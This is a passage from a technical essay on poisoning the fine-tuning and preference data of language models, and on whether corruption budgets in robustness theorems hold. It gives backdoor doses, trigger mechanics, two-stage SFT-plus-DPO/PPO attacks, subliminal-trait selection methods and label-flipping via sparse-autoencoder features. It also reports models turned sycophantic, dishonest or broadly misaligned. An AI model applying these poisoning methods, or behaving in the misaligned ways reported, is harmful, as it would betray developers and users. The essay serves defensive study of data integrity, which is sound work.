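Outside these conditions, clean data can still dilute poison. With 500 poisoned lists, two runs reached rates of 10% and 24% when there were 25,000 clean lists, but 0% and 2% when there were 200,000. At that size, most batches contained no poisoned examples. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the rate stayed between 42% and 62% as the number of clean lists rose to 400,000. A large enough dose also works without any clean data, as when Gemma 3 4B learned the backdoor from 50,000 poisoned lists alone.

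### Telling the trigger from the task

Every poisoned list is a number task for Michael, so the poisoned lists alone can't show whether the German influence goes with number tasks or with Michael. Clean lists show that it goes with Michael, because they are number tasks without any German influence.

Clarke and colleagues express this as a ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large weights. Let the trait be 1 on poisoned examples and 0 on clean ones, and let $b_{\text{task}}$ and $b_{\text{trig}}$ be the parts of it that the fit assigns to the task and the trigger. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples of the same task, the fit minimises

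$$n_p(1-b_{\text{task}}-b_{\text{trig}})^2+n_c\,b_{\text{task}}^2+a\,b_{\text{task}}^2+c\,b_{\text{trig}}^2.$$

The last two terms are the penalty. It has the same effect as $a$ extra examples with the task but no trait, and $c$ extra examples with the trigger but no trait. Clarke and colleagues assume that the network represents the whole task much more strongly than a mere name, which makes $a$ much smaller than $c$. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

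$$b_{\text{trig}}=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+n_c)}.$$

With 40 poisoned examples, $a=1$, $c=10$ and no clean data, the trigger gets $1/(1+0.25+10)$, or 9% of the trait, and the task gets 89%. An ordinary question from Michael contains the trigger but not the task, so the model shows only 9% of the trait. Adding 99 clean examples raises the trigger's share to $1/(1+0.25+0.1)$, or 74%, and lowers the task's to 7%. More clean data can't raise the trigger's share above 80%. That ceiling depends on the number of poisoned examples, so too small a dose does nothing, however much clean data surrounds it.

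The same fit also predicts the trait's drop from 98% to 81% on number tasks from Michael, where both parts apply. So the clean examples weaken the poison on prompts like the poisoned ones, as a developer would expect, but strengthen it almost everywhere else the trigger appears.

This example has a single training stage, a linear model and two fixed features, much like the learners in the theorems. Clean data can therefore help an attacker even when the learner is as simple as the fourth premise requires. The example doesn't contradict the theorems, because the clean data don't cover ordinary questions from Michael. But it reverses the usual role of coverage, because the clean lists give the learner better information about the task, which helps it identify what the attacker's examples have in common.

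Measurements inside the network support the explanation. A model trained only on 100,000 poisoned lists shifted slightly towards German on every prompt, by 100 units for Michael and 51 for other names. A direct instruction to speak German produces a shift of 736. In a model trained on 5,000 of those lists plus the clean ones, the shift was 600 for Michael, and the change for other names had little to do with German.

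The formula predicts that no amount of poison works on its own, but poison alone worked on Gemma. The formula also doesn't account for batches or optimisers.

Apart from the digit classifier, the models have 4 or 8 billion parameters, and nearly all the runs trained a small add-on to the network instead of all its weights. When Clarke and colleagues trained all the weights of Gemma, it learned the backdoor but later lost it in six of nine runs. None of the experiments used preference data, but the regression argument should carry over to comparisons because it requires only that two features always occur together. One could test this by poisoning comparisons about a single kind of task, adding clean ones about the same task, and trying the trigger on unrelated prompts.

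### Two doses in two stages

Sanderson and colleagues poisoned both the fine-tuning data and the preference data, which often come from different suppliers. Their supervised fine-tuning set had 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which were refusals of harmful requests. They poisoned some of these 4,500 examples by adding the trigger sentence to the request and replacing the refusal with a harmful answer.

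Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, gave an attack success rate above 90% at the end of fine-tuning. DPO or PPO on clean data then reduced that rate to nearly zero in all four models, whereas the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* survived later safety training. A developer who tested the finished model would conclude that the problem had gone away.

But the backdoor had not disappeared completely, since a little poison in the preference data brought it back. The table gives results for Qwen3-1.7B with DPO. The numbers of preference records are based on the assumption that Sanderson and colleagues used all 42,537 harmlessness comparisons in the Anthropic dataset.

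| Poisoned refusals | Poisoned preference pairs | Poisoned records in all | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (180) | None | 180 | 0% |
| 2% (90) | 0.5% (213) | 303 | 60.8% |
| 0.5% (about 22) | 1% (425) | 447 | 100% |
| None | 1.5% (638) | 638 | 92.8% |
| None | 2% (851) | 851 | 100% |

Sanderson and colleagues call the two attacks additive under DPO, and treat 2% plus 0.5% as a larger total than 0.5% plus 1%. Adding these percentages is misleading because they are shares of different datasets, and the 2.5% total contains fewer poisoned records than the 1.5% total. Splitting the poison still helps when measured in records, since 447 records across two stages worked slightly better than 638 in one. But 1.5% poison in the preference data was already dangerous by itself, so this is a weak example of harmless doses combining.

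PPO provides a stronger example of separate attacks adding up. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's data or 2% of the refusals had almost no effect on its own, but doing both produced a working backdoor in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The attack failed on Qwen3-1.7B even when 10% of the reward data was poisoned. Rando and Tramèr did get a backdoor by poisoning 5% of the preference data, but they used other models and a more unusual trigger, so the threshold depends on the set-up.

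The poisoned fine-tuning probably supplies what a poisoned reward model lacks by itself, a language model that writes harmful answers for PPO to reward. The formula for the best policy, from the first section, makes the same point. Dividing its value for a harmful answer by its value for a safe one gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{harmful})}{\pi^*(\text{safe})}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{harmful})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{safe})}\;e^{(r_{\text{harmful}}-r_{\text{safe}})/\beta}.$$

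Poison in the fine-tuning data changes the first factor, and poison in the preference data changes the second. As an invented example, suppose that after the trigger a clean reference model writes one harmful answer for every million safe ones, and a poisoned one writes ten for every safe one. Training on honest preference labels divides these odds by 10,000, while training on poisoned labels multiplies them by 10. If only the fine-tuning data is poisoned, the final model answers harmfully after the trigger about once in 1,000 times. If only the preference data is poisoned, it does so about once in 100,000 times. If both are poisoned, the odds are 100 to 1, and it does so 99% of the time.

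The formula shows why harm need not add up across stages, even in an idealised pipeline. It describes the ideal end point of both PPO and DPO, so it doesn't explain why DPO was easier to attack or why the smallest model resisted PPO.

This is a serious difficulty for a corruption budget. The theorems take the reference model as given, so poison in the fine-tuning data doesn't count toward $C$ or ε. In the PPO experiments, the same preference dataset with 5% poison was harmless after clean fine-tuning and dangerous after poisoned fine-tuning. A limit on the preference data alone can't distinguish these cases, so it would have to be low enough to be safe even after the worst fine-tuning data the developer might have bought. Data from two suppliers could each stay below a limit that looked safe in separate tests and still be dangerous in combination.

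However, the two attacks add up only when they share a trigger. When Sanderson and colleagues gave the two stages different triggers, each trigger had roughly the effect of its own attack alone. With DPO, a clean reward model gave Llama's answers an average score of 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the fine-tuning trigger and −5.23 with the preference trigger. With PPO, the fine-tuning trigger had no measurable effect. Attackers who don't know about each other are therefore less of a worry than one attacker who can poison both datasets. A clean DPO stage between the two attacks also suppressed the fine-tuning backdoor enough that a poisoned reward model could no longer revive it.

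### Records with nothing wrong in them

A budget is a count of corrupted records, but in some attacks no single record looks corrupted. The German number lists are a case of subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data with no visible connection to it. In the standard demonstration, a model told to love owls writes number sequences, and another copy of the same model comes to prefer owls after training on those sequences.

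Preference labels can carry such a trait too. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral model wrote lists of numbers, and a judge told to love cats, lions or pandas only chose between them. Training the neutral model on these choices moved it towards the judge's favourite animal. The shifts were small, and clearest for cats and lions. The biased judge supplied every label, so the corrupted fraction was 100%, if "corrupted" is the right word. An inspector would find no false label, because neither of two random lists is better than the other.

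A judge's bias can also pass to a model through scores instead of labels. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models of 1 to 2 billion parameters on a biased judge's scores for invented words or numbers. They established that the bias transferred in 17 of 48 versions of the experiment. A typical effect changed the relative likelihood of two animal names by around 7%, which was usually too little to change the model's answers.

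An attacker can even use genuine human preferences and leave every label alone. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, study a method called logit-linear selection, which picks pairs from an existing preference dataset. For a prompt $p$ with preferred response $r^+$ and rejected response $r^-$, the method computes

$$w=\log\frac{\pi(r^+\mid p,s)}{\pi(r^-\mid p,s)}-\log\frac{\pi(r^+\mid p)}{\pi(r^-\mid p)},$$

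where $s$ is an instruction such as "You love owls." The score is high if the instruction makes a teacher model lean further towards the response that people preferred. The attacker keeps the highest-scoring pairs and discards the rest. DPO on the selected pairs can then give a model the trait, though the pairs seem to have nothing to do with it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the method also works on models unrelated to the teacher.

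In the goldfish example, removing votes can be as effective as falsifying them. Instead of flipping 46 of the 73 votes for the obedient poem, an attacker can delete 63 of them. That leaves 10 votes against 27, which is the same 27% share, and every remaining vote is honest. These deletions don't count toward a budget for altered records. A budget could also count missing records, but a developer who receives only the finished dataset can't know how many were removed. Whoever compiles a dataset is much better placed to carry out this attack than an ordinary annotator.

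Feng and colleagues found that restricting how a model can change during training can strengthen a hidden trait. In logit-linear selection, a heavier drift penalty β in DPO, which holds the model closer to its starting point, strengthened the trait, and a small β produced no transfer. The contrast was sharper for number lists. When they trained all the weights on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that favoured cats, the model named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% when they trained only the smallest possible add-on. They suggest that training a restricted model favours a simple change that fits all the data, and that the hidden trait is such a change.

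The most worrying cases don't require an attacker. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) report in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* that a dataset of business skills Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7 made the model more dishonest, which was discovered only after release. Their own search produced 6,575 ordinary-looking fine-tuning datasets with unexpected effects. Machine learning researchers who read a sample of these datasets picked the right effect 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither example involves preference labels, but both are hard to describe as a number of corrupted records.

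### When a little bad data has broad effects

Emergent misalignment is the reverse case. The bad records are easy to see, but the harm extends far beyond their subject. In the original 2025 experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure answers. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) repeated this at OpenAI with bad advice in several fields, and also with reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded incorrect answers. The reinforcement learning version is closer to preference training, because the model receives only a score. A theorem with fixed features would account for the loss on the coding tasks but not for any effect on medical advice, unless those features included something like "answers as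 a malicious character would".

Yet their results also best support the view that harm depends on dose. They kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Broad misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. Below those levels, their tests found almost none, although an internal feature they associate with a toxic persona was already more active at 5%. The damage was also easy to undo. About 200 benign examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code, and correct health advice nearly eliminated it despite coming from a different field.

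Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that these tests can miss misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked it the usual test questions. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When they asked it to format its answers as a piece of Python text, which resembled the coding tasks, the rate rose to 25% with 90% insecure code and 22% with 20%. If the rate were proportional to the share of insecure code, the second figure would have been less than 6%. On some questions, a larger share of insecure code made the model less misaligned.

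The OpenAI result on reversal mostly stands, though. After 10,000 benign examples, Dubiński and colleagues found misaligned answers in only 0.41% of cases with the coding format, which is about ten times the rate without it but still small. The order of the data therefore seems to matter a good deal, since benign examples hid the problem behind a cue when mixed in with the bad ones but removed most of it when they came afterwards.

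Evidence also suggests that the harm spreads in a fairly regular pattern. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far 822 test prompts lay from the harmful training data in the model's internal representation before fine-tuning. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the answer became after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Since the distances come from the original model, its features may be stable enough to treat as fixed. But the theorems require those features to be written down in advance, which nobody can do. The features also depend on more than meaning, since rewriting the same advice as code, or the same code as advice, roughly halved the misalignment.

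It is thus a fair approximation to say that harm rises smoothly with the amount of poison and that separate attacks add up, if the attacks have no trigger, occur in a single training stage, and are tested on prompts similar to the training data. Wang and colleagues' mixtures behave that way, and where harm stays near zero until a quarter of the data is bad, a straight line is a cautious estimate. The approximation is tolerable for poison split between fine-tuning and DPO, if the poison is measured by number of records. It fails when the behaviour depends on a trigger, when the same attacker also reaches a stage before PPO, and when the corruption lies in which records the dataset contains. In those cases a developer can't add up the results of separate tests and has to test the model that the whole pipeline produces.

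## Errors and tampering in real labelling work

The fifth premise is that untampered labels are independent draws from one preference model with one true reward, and that they outnumber the false ones. In the experiments so far, researchers knew which records were false because they had falsified those records. A developer who buys labels doesn't know which are false, and most of the public evidence about real labelling work comes from small agreement studies and from journalists who obtained internal documents.

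### Disagreement without corruption

People who compare responses often disagree. The 73% agreement that Ouyang and colleagues measured between contractors is fairly typical. *TaP* (2025), which presents a method for generating preference data, found that people agreed on almost 80% of 300 pairs, and cites 60% to 75% for comparison. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three people rated each of 400 pairs of replies from a dementia-care assistant. Their Fleiss' κ was 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive and agreed only 56% of the time.

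It is tempting to turn a disagreement rate of 25% to 35% into a corrupted fraction of about 0.3. But the Bradley–Terry model already expects honest people to disagree. If each person prefers the better response with probability $p$, two people disagree with probability

$$2p(1-p).$$

Setting the disagreement rate to 0.30 gives $p=0.82$, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.5. Honest labels alone would therefore produce 30% disagreement if every pair split 82 to 18, though other explanations also fit that figure.

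| Where the labels come from | How often two labels disagree | Corrupted fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair splits 82 to 18 | 30% | 0 |
| 40% of pairs are unanimous and the rest are coin tosses | 30% | 0 |
| Every pair has one right answer, which each person misses 18% of the time | 30% | 18% |
| Both labels come from the same faulty chatbot, which always repeats itself | 0% | Unknown |

Even if all disagreement is error, the error rate is 18%, not 30%. High agreement, as in the last row, does not establish accuracy. *TaP* found that AI annotators agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, but we would also expect high agreement if they made the same mistakes.

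Using the wrong value of ε can do real damage. Suppose a developer sets ε to 0.3 and runs the trimming method of Mandal and colleagues on the 100 honest goldfish votes. The method drops 30 votes, including all 27 for the disobedient poem. The remaining 70 are unanimous, so they put no limit on the fitted reward gap.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) has some evidence on which row is closest to the truth, although it studies text classification, not preferences. Language models disagreed with people mostly on the texts that also divided people, and the models disagreed with each other on those texts too. This suggests that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous material, as in the second row.

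The premise can still fail when annotators disagree honestly because they want different things. Suppose a third goldfish poem follows the rule in half of its sentences. Half of the annotators care about the rule, and for them the reward gap is 3 between the obedient and half-obedient poems and another 3 between the half-obedient and disobedient ones. The other annotators don't care and toss a coin. The obedient poem then gets 73% of the votes against the half-obedient one, which gets 73% against the disobedient one. A Bradley–Terry model that fits both figures predicts that the obedient poem will get 88% of the votes against the disobedient one, but the actual share is 75%.

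Nobody in this example made a mistake, yet no single reward fits all three comparisons. If a million comparisons were split equally among the three kinds, about 42,000 honest labels would have to count as flips under the theorem. The regret bound of Di and colleagues stops guaranteeing anything at roughly that number of flips.

### Honest votes for flattery

In April 2025, honest feedback helped make a deployed product worse. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on April 24 and 25 that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, and began withdrawing it on April 28. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including the use of the user votes mentioned earlier. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and says that user votes sometimes favour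 agreeable answers. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Users' votes can make the total reward favour flattery even when none of the votes is false. In an invented example, the main signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' votes score the flattering one 1.5 points above the candid one. If the votes make up 20% of the total reward, the candid answer leads by 0.5. If they make up half, the flattering answer leads by 0.25. The ranking reverses once the votes' share passes 40%, with no change to either set of labels.

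Whether this counts as corruption depends on what the true reward is. If it is what users like at the moment they vote, the premise may well hold, and a theorem would correctly predict a model that users like. If it is what OpenAI wanted, the votes were biased in a consistent direction, and collecting more of them would only have given a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. The theorems assume that the true reward is already defined, so they can't be used to decide which definition a developer should choose.

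The usual checks didn't catch the problem. OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but that trial relied partly on the same kind of votes as the training, so it shared their bias. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the pre-release evaluations tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model. It is unclear how much of the problem the votes caused. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it also suspects that the model's memory of past conversations made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

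### Contractors who ask a chatbot

Some people paid to label data use AI to do it. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media, draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects. According to one document, these projects can include more than 10,000 contractors. All three contractors said the rules forbid reviewers to use AI, and two said people had lost their jobs for it. One said that in a group of thousands, "there are tons that have been caught". Another admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

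Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, which recruits people to train AI. Mercor told Cox that its contracts prohibit the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. Neither company gave a number. Dellinger (2026) asked OpenAI about the dismissals but had received no reply when *AI Contractors Shouldn't Use AI to Evaluate AI Model, Says AI Company* came out.

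Dismissal counts include only workers who were caught, and reviewers rely largely on guesswork to catch them. The documents tell reviewers not to use detection software because it is unreliable. Instead, reviewers look for repeated words, typical AI punctuation and suspiciously fast work, and they must not tell a worker what raised suspicion. Most of these clues appear only in written comments, so when a contractor just clicks on the better response, reviewers can check little besides the time taken.

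Earlier work at Scale AI, a large labelling firm, had similar problems. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises an investigation by the magazine Inc. into a Scale programme that trained Google's models. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors submitted gibberish, false information and reasoning written by ChatGPT. A former manager said Scale once assigned 800 spammers to the manager's team. Some of the people Scale caught returned using a VPN, which hides a user's location. Scale advised supervisors to use detection software, which OpenAI's contractors must now avoid. A Scale spokesperson called the story inaccurate and said the company removed spam before anything reached customers. Much of this material was written text, so it is better evidence of careless work in general than of false preference labels.

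In the theorems, a chatbot's label counts as false only if it differs from the one the worker would have chosen. *TaP* found that people and AI annotators agreed on roughly 80% of pairs or more. If 1% of a million labels came from chatbots, perhaps 2,000 would differ. In the running example with ten features, that adds about 190,000 to a regret bound of 95,000. The theorems allow false labels to depend on each other in any way, so only the number of false labels affects the bound, and nobody outside these companies knows that number.

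Shared errors matter to a developer who pays for several labels per pair and takes a majority vote. Suppose three people each label 20% of pairs wrong, independently. Their majority is wrong on 10.4% of pairs. If two of them instead submit the same chatbot's answers, which are also wrong on 20% of pairs, their matching labels always form the majority, so the majority is wrong on 20%. The third person's label never changes the result, and the agreement between the other two makes the result look more reliable than it is.

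### One judge for every record

Many developers use AI judges to label preference data, and one model may label an entire dataset. ε is supposed to limit how much of the data an adversary can alter, and anyone who controls the judge can alter every label. A judge that gets 8% of the pairs wrong therefore doesn't justify setting ε to 8%. A backdoor that responds to one prompt in 10,000 would produce only about 100 false labels in a million, but those could be all the labels on prompts with the trigger, leaving no correct ones for a robust method to use.

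Labels from a single judge can also fail to show how strongly people prefer one response to another. If the judge always gives the same verdict on the same pair, the obedient goldfish poem gets 100 votes out of 100 instead of 73, and the Bradley–Terry fit has no finite estimate of the reward difference for that pair.

Some of a judge's errors, such as those that depend on the order of the responses, are easier to handle. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a relatively strong judge, MiniMax-M2.7, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two responses swapped places. If the developer randomizes the order, those pairs get random labels, which are a mild form of noise. Asking the same model repeatedly doesn't help much with the other errors, because its votes are correlated. In juries made up of copies of one model, the correlations were 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 and 0.66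 to 0.71 for MiniMax.

Different models make more sense as a jury, but they also share errors. A standard formula converts $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation $\rho$ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

However many judges a developer adds, the effective number of independent judges, $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$, stays below $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, made ten judges by giving each of five small open models two prompts, and tested them on preference pairs. They found $\rho = 0.21$, so the ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones.

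More capable judges were more accurate, but more of their errors coincided. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs from a standard test of reward models. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. At that correlation, two judges that are each wrong on 8% of pairs would both be wrong on 4.8% of pairs, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the three models averaged 71% accuracy, but their majority vote was right on only 68%.

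Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the reference labels, since three good judges would all be marked wrong on a pair whose reference label is wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly flipping up to 10% of the reference labels hardly changed the correlation among the open models. That is reassuring about random mistakes, but label mistakes could still explain some of the errors the best judges share.

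*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used a firmer reference, the majority opinion of 100 people on each item. In the main task, nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were correct 91% of the time. Together they were worth 2.2 independent judges on this task and 2.0 on a preference task. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or combining their votes in other established ways, recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even with access to the correct answers.

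Hossain and colleagues got better results by mixing strong and weak judges. The correlation between frontier models' errors and small open models' errors was only 0.07. Adding five open models to six frontier ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, and the majority's accuracy from 90% to 91.5%. But a low correlation doesn't prove that a panel is safe. When Hossain and colleagues concentrated errors in a small group of judges, the measured correlation could fall while majority decisions became less reliable. An attacker who compromised two or three judges in a panel might produce the same pattern.

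### Several imperfect sources

Majority voting can fail even when most annotators are honest. Suppose honest annotators pick the better response with probability $a$, and dishonest ones always pick the worse. In a large crowd, the majority is right only if the honest share $h$ satisfies $ha>\tfrac12$. This requires an honest share above about 68% when $a=0.73$, and above about 91% when $a=0.55$. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in its own setting. If the experts are weak and everyone else may be adversarial, its guarantee requires a crowd made up almost entirely of experts.

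Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, drop the assumption that most labels are clean. In each of $K$ rounds, a learner compares its own behaviour with that of a fixed reference policy and gets one label from each of $M$ sources. An ideal judge would prefer the learner's behaviour with probability $p_k^*$, and source $m$ does so with probability $p_k^m$. Every source may be wrong in every round, and they may all be wrong in the same direction, as long as each one satisfies

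$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big|p_k^m-p_k^*\big|\le\omega.$$

In the simplest version of the problem, where the learner knows how its environment responds, the regret is then of order $\sqrt{K/M}+\omega$, ignoring logarithms and the complexity of the reward. More sources reduce the first term, because their random errors average out, but not the second. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can do better in general.

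This theory handles the shared errors of AI judges more naturally than a corrupted fraction does. It only requires the labels to be independent given the pair being compared. Two judges that always prefer the longer answer meet that condition, and their shared error is included in $\omega$. The same would apply to users who vote for flattery.

However, $\omega$ has to be very small. With 40 sources and a million rounds, the first term is about 158, ignoring constants. The second term exceeds it once a source's probabilities are off by more than 0.016 percentage points on average. Shi and colleagues point out that regret can grow more slowly than the number of rounds only if the average error tends to zero. A workforce with a lasting preference for agreeable answers doesn't meet that condition.

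Even a single saboteur makes the required bound large. If one of the 40 sources reverses its preference on pairs that split 73 to 27, it is off by 0.46 in each round, so $\omega$ must be at least 460,000. The average over all 40 sources is off by only 0.0115 per round, or 11,500 in total. Because the theorem uses the worst source, its assumption is stricter in this case than assuming a clean majority.

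Pooling the labels and ignoring the bias can be much worse. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which regret grows like $\omega\sqrt K$. With $\omega = 100$ and a million rounds, that is 100,000 instead of 100. Their algorithm avoids this by giving less weight to uncertain comparisons, much like the algorithm of Di and colleagues.

### Organised poisoning of the web

People have organised to poison AI training data in 2026, but they target text on the web. Poison Fountain, which launched in January, tries to get AI companies' web crawlers to collect corrupted training data. Futurism, citing a source who spoke to The Register, reports that Poison Fountain's members work for major American AI companies. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reported that a Reddit group devoted to poisoning had 46,000 followers in August. The stated goal, according to TechRadar's *The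 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, is to make future models less useful.

In June, DuckDuckGo's AI search feature generated the false claim that President Trump had died of rabies. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, attributes this partly to the Reddit campaign and partly to the AI's own mistakes in combining sources. The feature was summarising search results, so the incident isn't evidence that anyone had poisoned a model's training. States and their allies may be a more persistent source of false text. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) audited Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, and found material from the pro-Russian Pravda network.

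This could affect preference labels only indirectly, through AI judges, which also learn from web text and might pick up a bias there that affects every record they label. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

### The public record

No malicious attack on a deployed model's preference data appears to have been publicly confirmed. The closest case is in Cox's article, where a contractor who had worked for various AI companies admitted trying to sabotage models by choosing responses at random or deliberately picking the worst ones. The contractor was unsure whether this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were also rating responses. Cox doesn't name the models, and nobody has shown that the sabotage affected them.

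The contractor's doubt seems reasonable. If 300 workers split a million comparisons equally, each supplies about 3,300 labels. One worker who reversed all of their labels would raise the regret bound in the running example from 95,000 to about 410,000. But around 75 such workers would be needed to flip 25% of the labels, the share Pathmanathan and colleagues needed to cause broad harm without a trigger.

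Outsiders have also had opportunities to tamper. In June 2025, *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) reported that Scale had left project files for three AI companies open on the web, and that some of the files were editable. Someone who changed the instructions in such a file could have affected the work of many honest annotators, though there is no report that anyone did.

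The lack of confirmed cases is some evidence that large attacks that change a model's ordinary behaviour haven't happened. OpenAI recognised GPT-4o's flattery within about three days of beginning the release, because it showed up in everyday conversations. People would probably notice a broadly sabotaged model just as quickly, even if the cause took longer to find.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that small backdoors are rare. Suppose 250 of a million records are poisoned, and a developer has a second person label a random sample of 10,000. The sample would contain two or three poisoned records on average, along with about 2,700 ordinary disagreements if people agree 73% of the time. An auditor might notice a strange word in a prompt, but a natural-sounding trigger would be very hard to spot.

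Companies also have little reason to disclose an attack they discover, and contractors often aren't allowed to. Cox's sources stayed anonymous because their employers don't let them speak to the press. *Data poisoning*, a guide from the security company Vectra AI, says that none of the surveys and analyst reports it checked measures how often data poisoning occurs. With so little reporting, nobody can use past incidents to estimate a realistic value of $C$ or ε for deliberate attacks.

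## Ways to make the bound hold

A developer who can't estimate how much corruption to expect can try to limit it instead. If a theorem requires $C\le1{,}000$, the developer can meet that condition with procedures that let through at most 1,000 false labels, no matter how many attackers there are or what they attempt.

### Limits on each contributor

The simplest procedure is a cap. If no annotator supplies more than $m$ labels and at most $k$ annotators collude, then

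$$C\le km.$$

In the running example of a million comparisons with ten features, the regret bound guarantees nothing beyond about 41,000 flipped labels. If forty annotators share the work equally, each supplies 25,000 labels, so the bound is still informative with one saboteur but not with two. With 10,000 annotators and a cap of 100 labels each, it is still informative with 410. Ten colluders could then flip at most 1,000 labels, which would make the bound twice what it is for clean data. The cap also gives the developer a value for $C$, which the algorithms require as an input.

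That number counts only sabotaged labels. If honest annotators get 1% of the labels wrong, they add 10,000 false labels, ten times as many as the ten colluders. A cap of 100 also doesn't stop a small backdoor, because three colluders can supply 300 poisoned records. Keeping ten colluders below 250 records would require a cap of 24, and a million labels would then take almost 42,000 annotators.

The developer also has to know $k$, which is hard when one person can open many accounts. Someone with 800 accounts, as many as there were spammers on one Scale AI team, could submit 80,000 false labels under a cap of 100 labels per account. Shared tools cause a similar problem without any fake accounts. If 500 of the 10,000 annotators paste their pairs into the same chatbot, whoever controls that chatbot controls 50,000 labels. So $k$ should count independent sources of judgement, and a developer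 can't identify those from a payroll. Nobody appears to have published a test of contributor caps on preference data.

### Who chooses the pairs

In the dataset that Rando and Tramèr poisoned, the same person wrote the prompt and judged the responses. If different people do these two jobs, the person judging can't add an invented trigger and has to work with phrases already in the prompts.

Assigning pairs at random makes the cap much more useful. Suppose a phrase occurs in 1,000 of the million records, and ten colluders supply 1,000 labels between them. If they can pick their own tasks, they can label every record with that phrase. If the developer assigns tasks at random, they get about one of those records. Their share of the labels on any common topic is then close to their share of the whole dataset, so honest labels cover every topic in the prompts.

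Random assignment doesn't restrain an insider who can read and edit the finished dataset. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that such a person could carry out by flipping labels alone. They trained reward models on about 102,000 safety comparisons and used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into interpretable features, to find 32 safety-related features. They then used these features to score each pair by how strongly its label rewarded safe behaviour. Flipping a small number of the highest-scoring pairs substantially lowered the reward model's safety score and hardly changed its score on ordinary chat.

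Prompt writers can still insert triggers, but an honest annotator will usually reject the harmful response, so a malicious writer needs an accomplice or an attack that works with correct labels.

### Three votes per pair

A developer can also buy three labels for each pair and keep the majority. Let $p$ be the share of annotators who collude, and suppose that they always vote for the worse response. With random assignment, they hold at least two of the three votes with probability

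$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3=3p^2-2p^3.$$

Suppose three randomly assigned annotators label each pair and the majority label is kept. If a fraction $p$ of the workforce colludes, colluders hold at least two of the three labels on an expected $3p^2 - 2p^3$ of pairs, which is 0.03% for $p=1\%$, 2.8% for 10% and 21.6% for 30%. If honest annotators always agreed, colluders at $p=1\%$ would decide only about 300 of a million pairs, compared with 10,000 when each pair has a single label.

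But honest annotators often disagree, and when two of them split, a single colluder decides the majority label. If a fraction $p$ of annotators collude and honest annotators prefer the better response with probability $a$, each vote favours it with probability $q=(1-p)a$, and the majority of three votes favours it with probability $3q^2-2q^3$. The table shows how many extra labels favour the worse response when 1% of annotators collude.

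| Honest annotators who prefer the better response | Extra false labels per million pairs, one vote | Majority of three votes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 300 |
| 95% | 9,500 | 2,950 |
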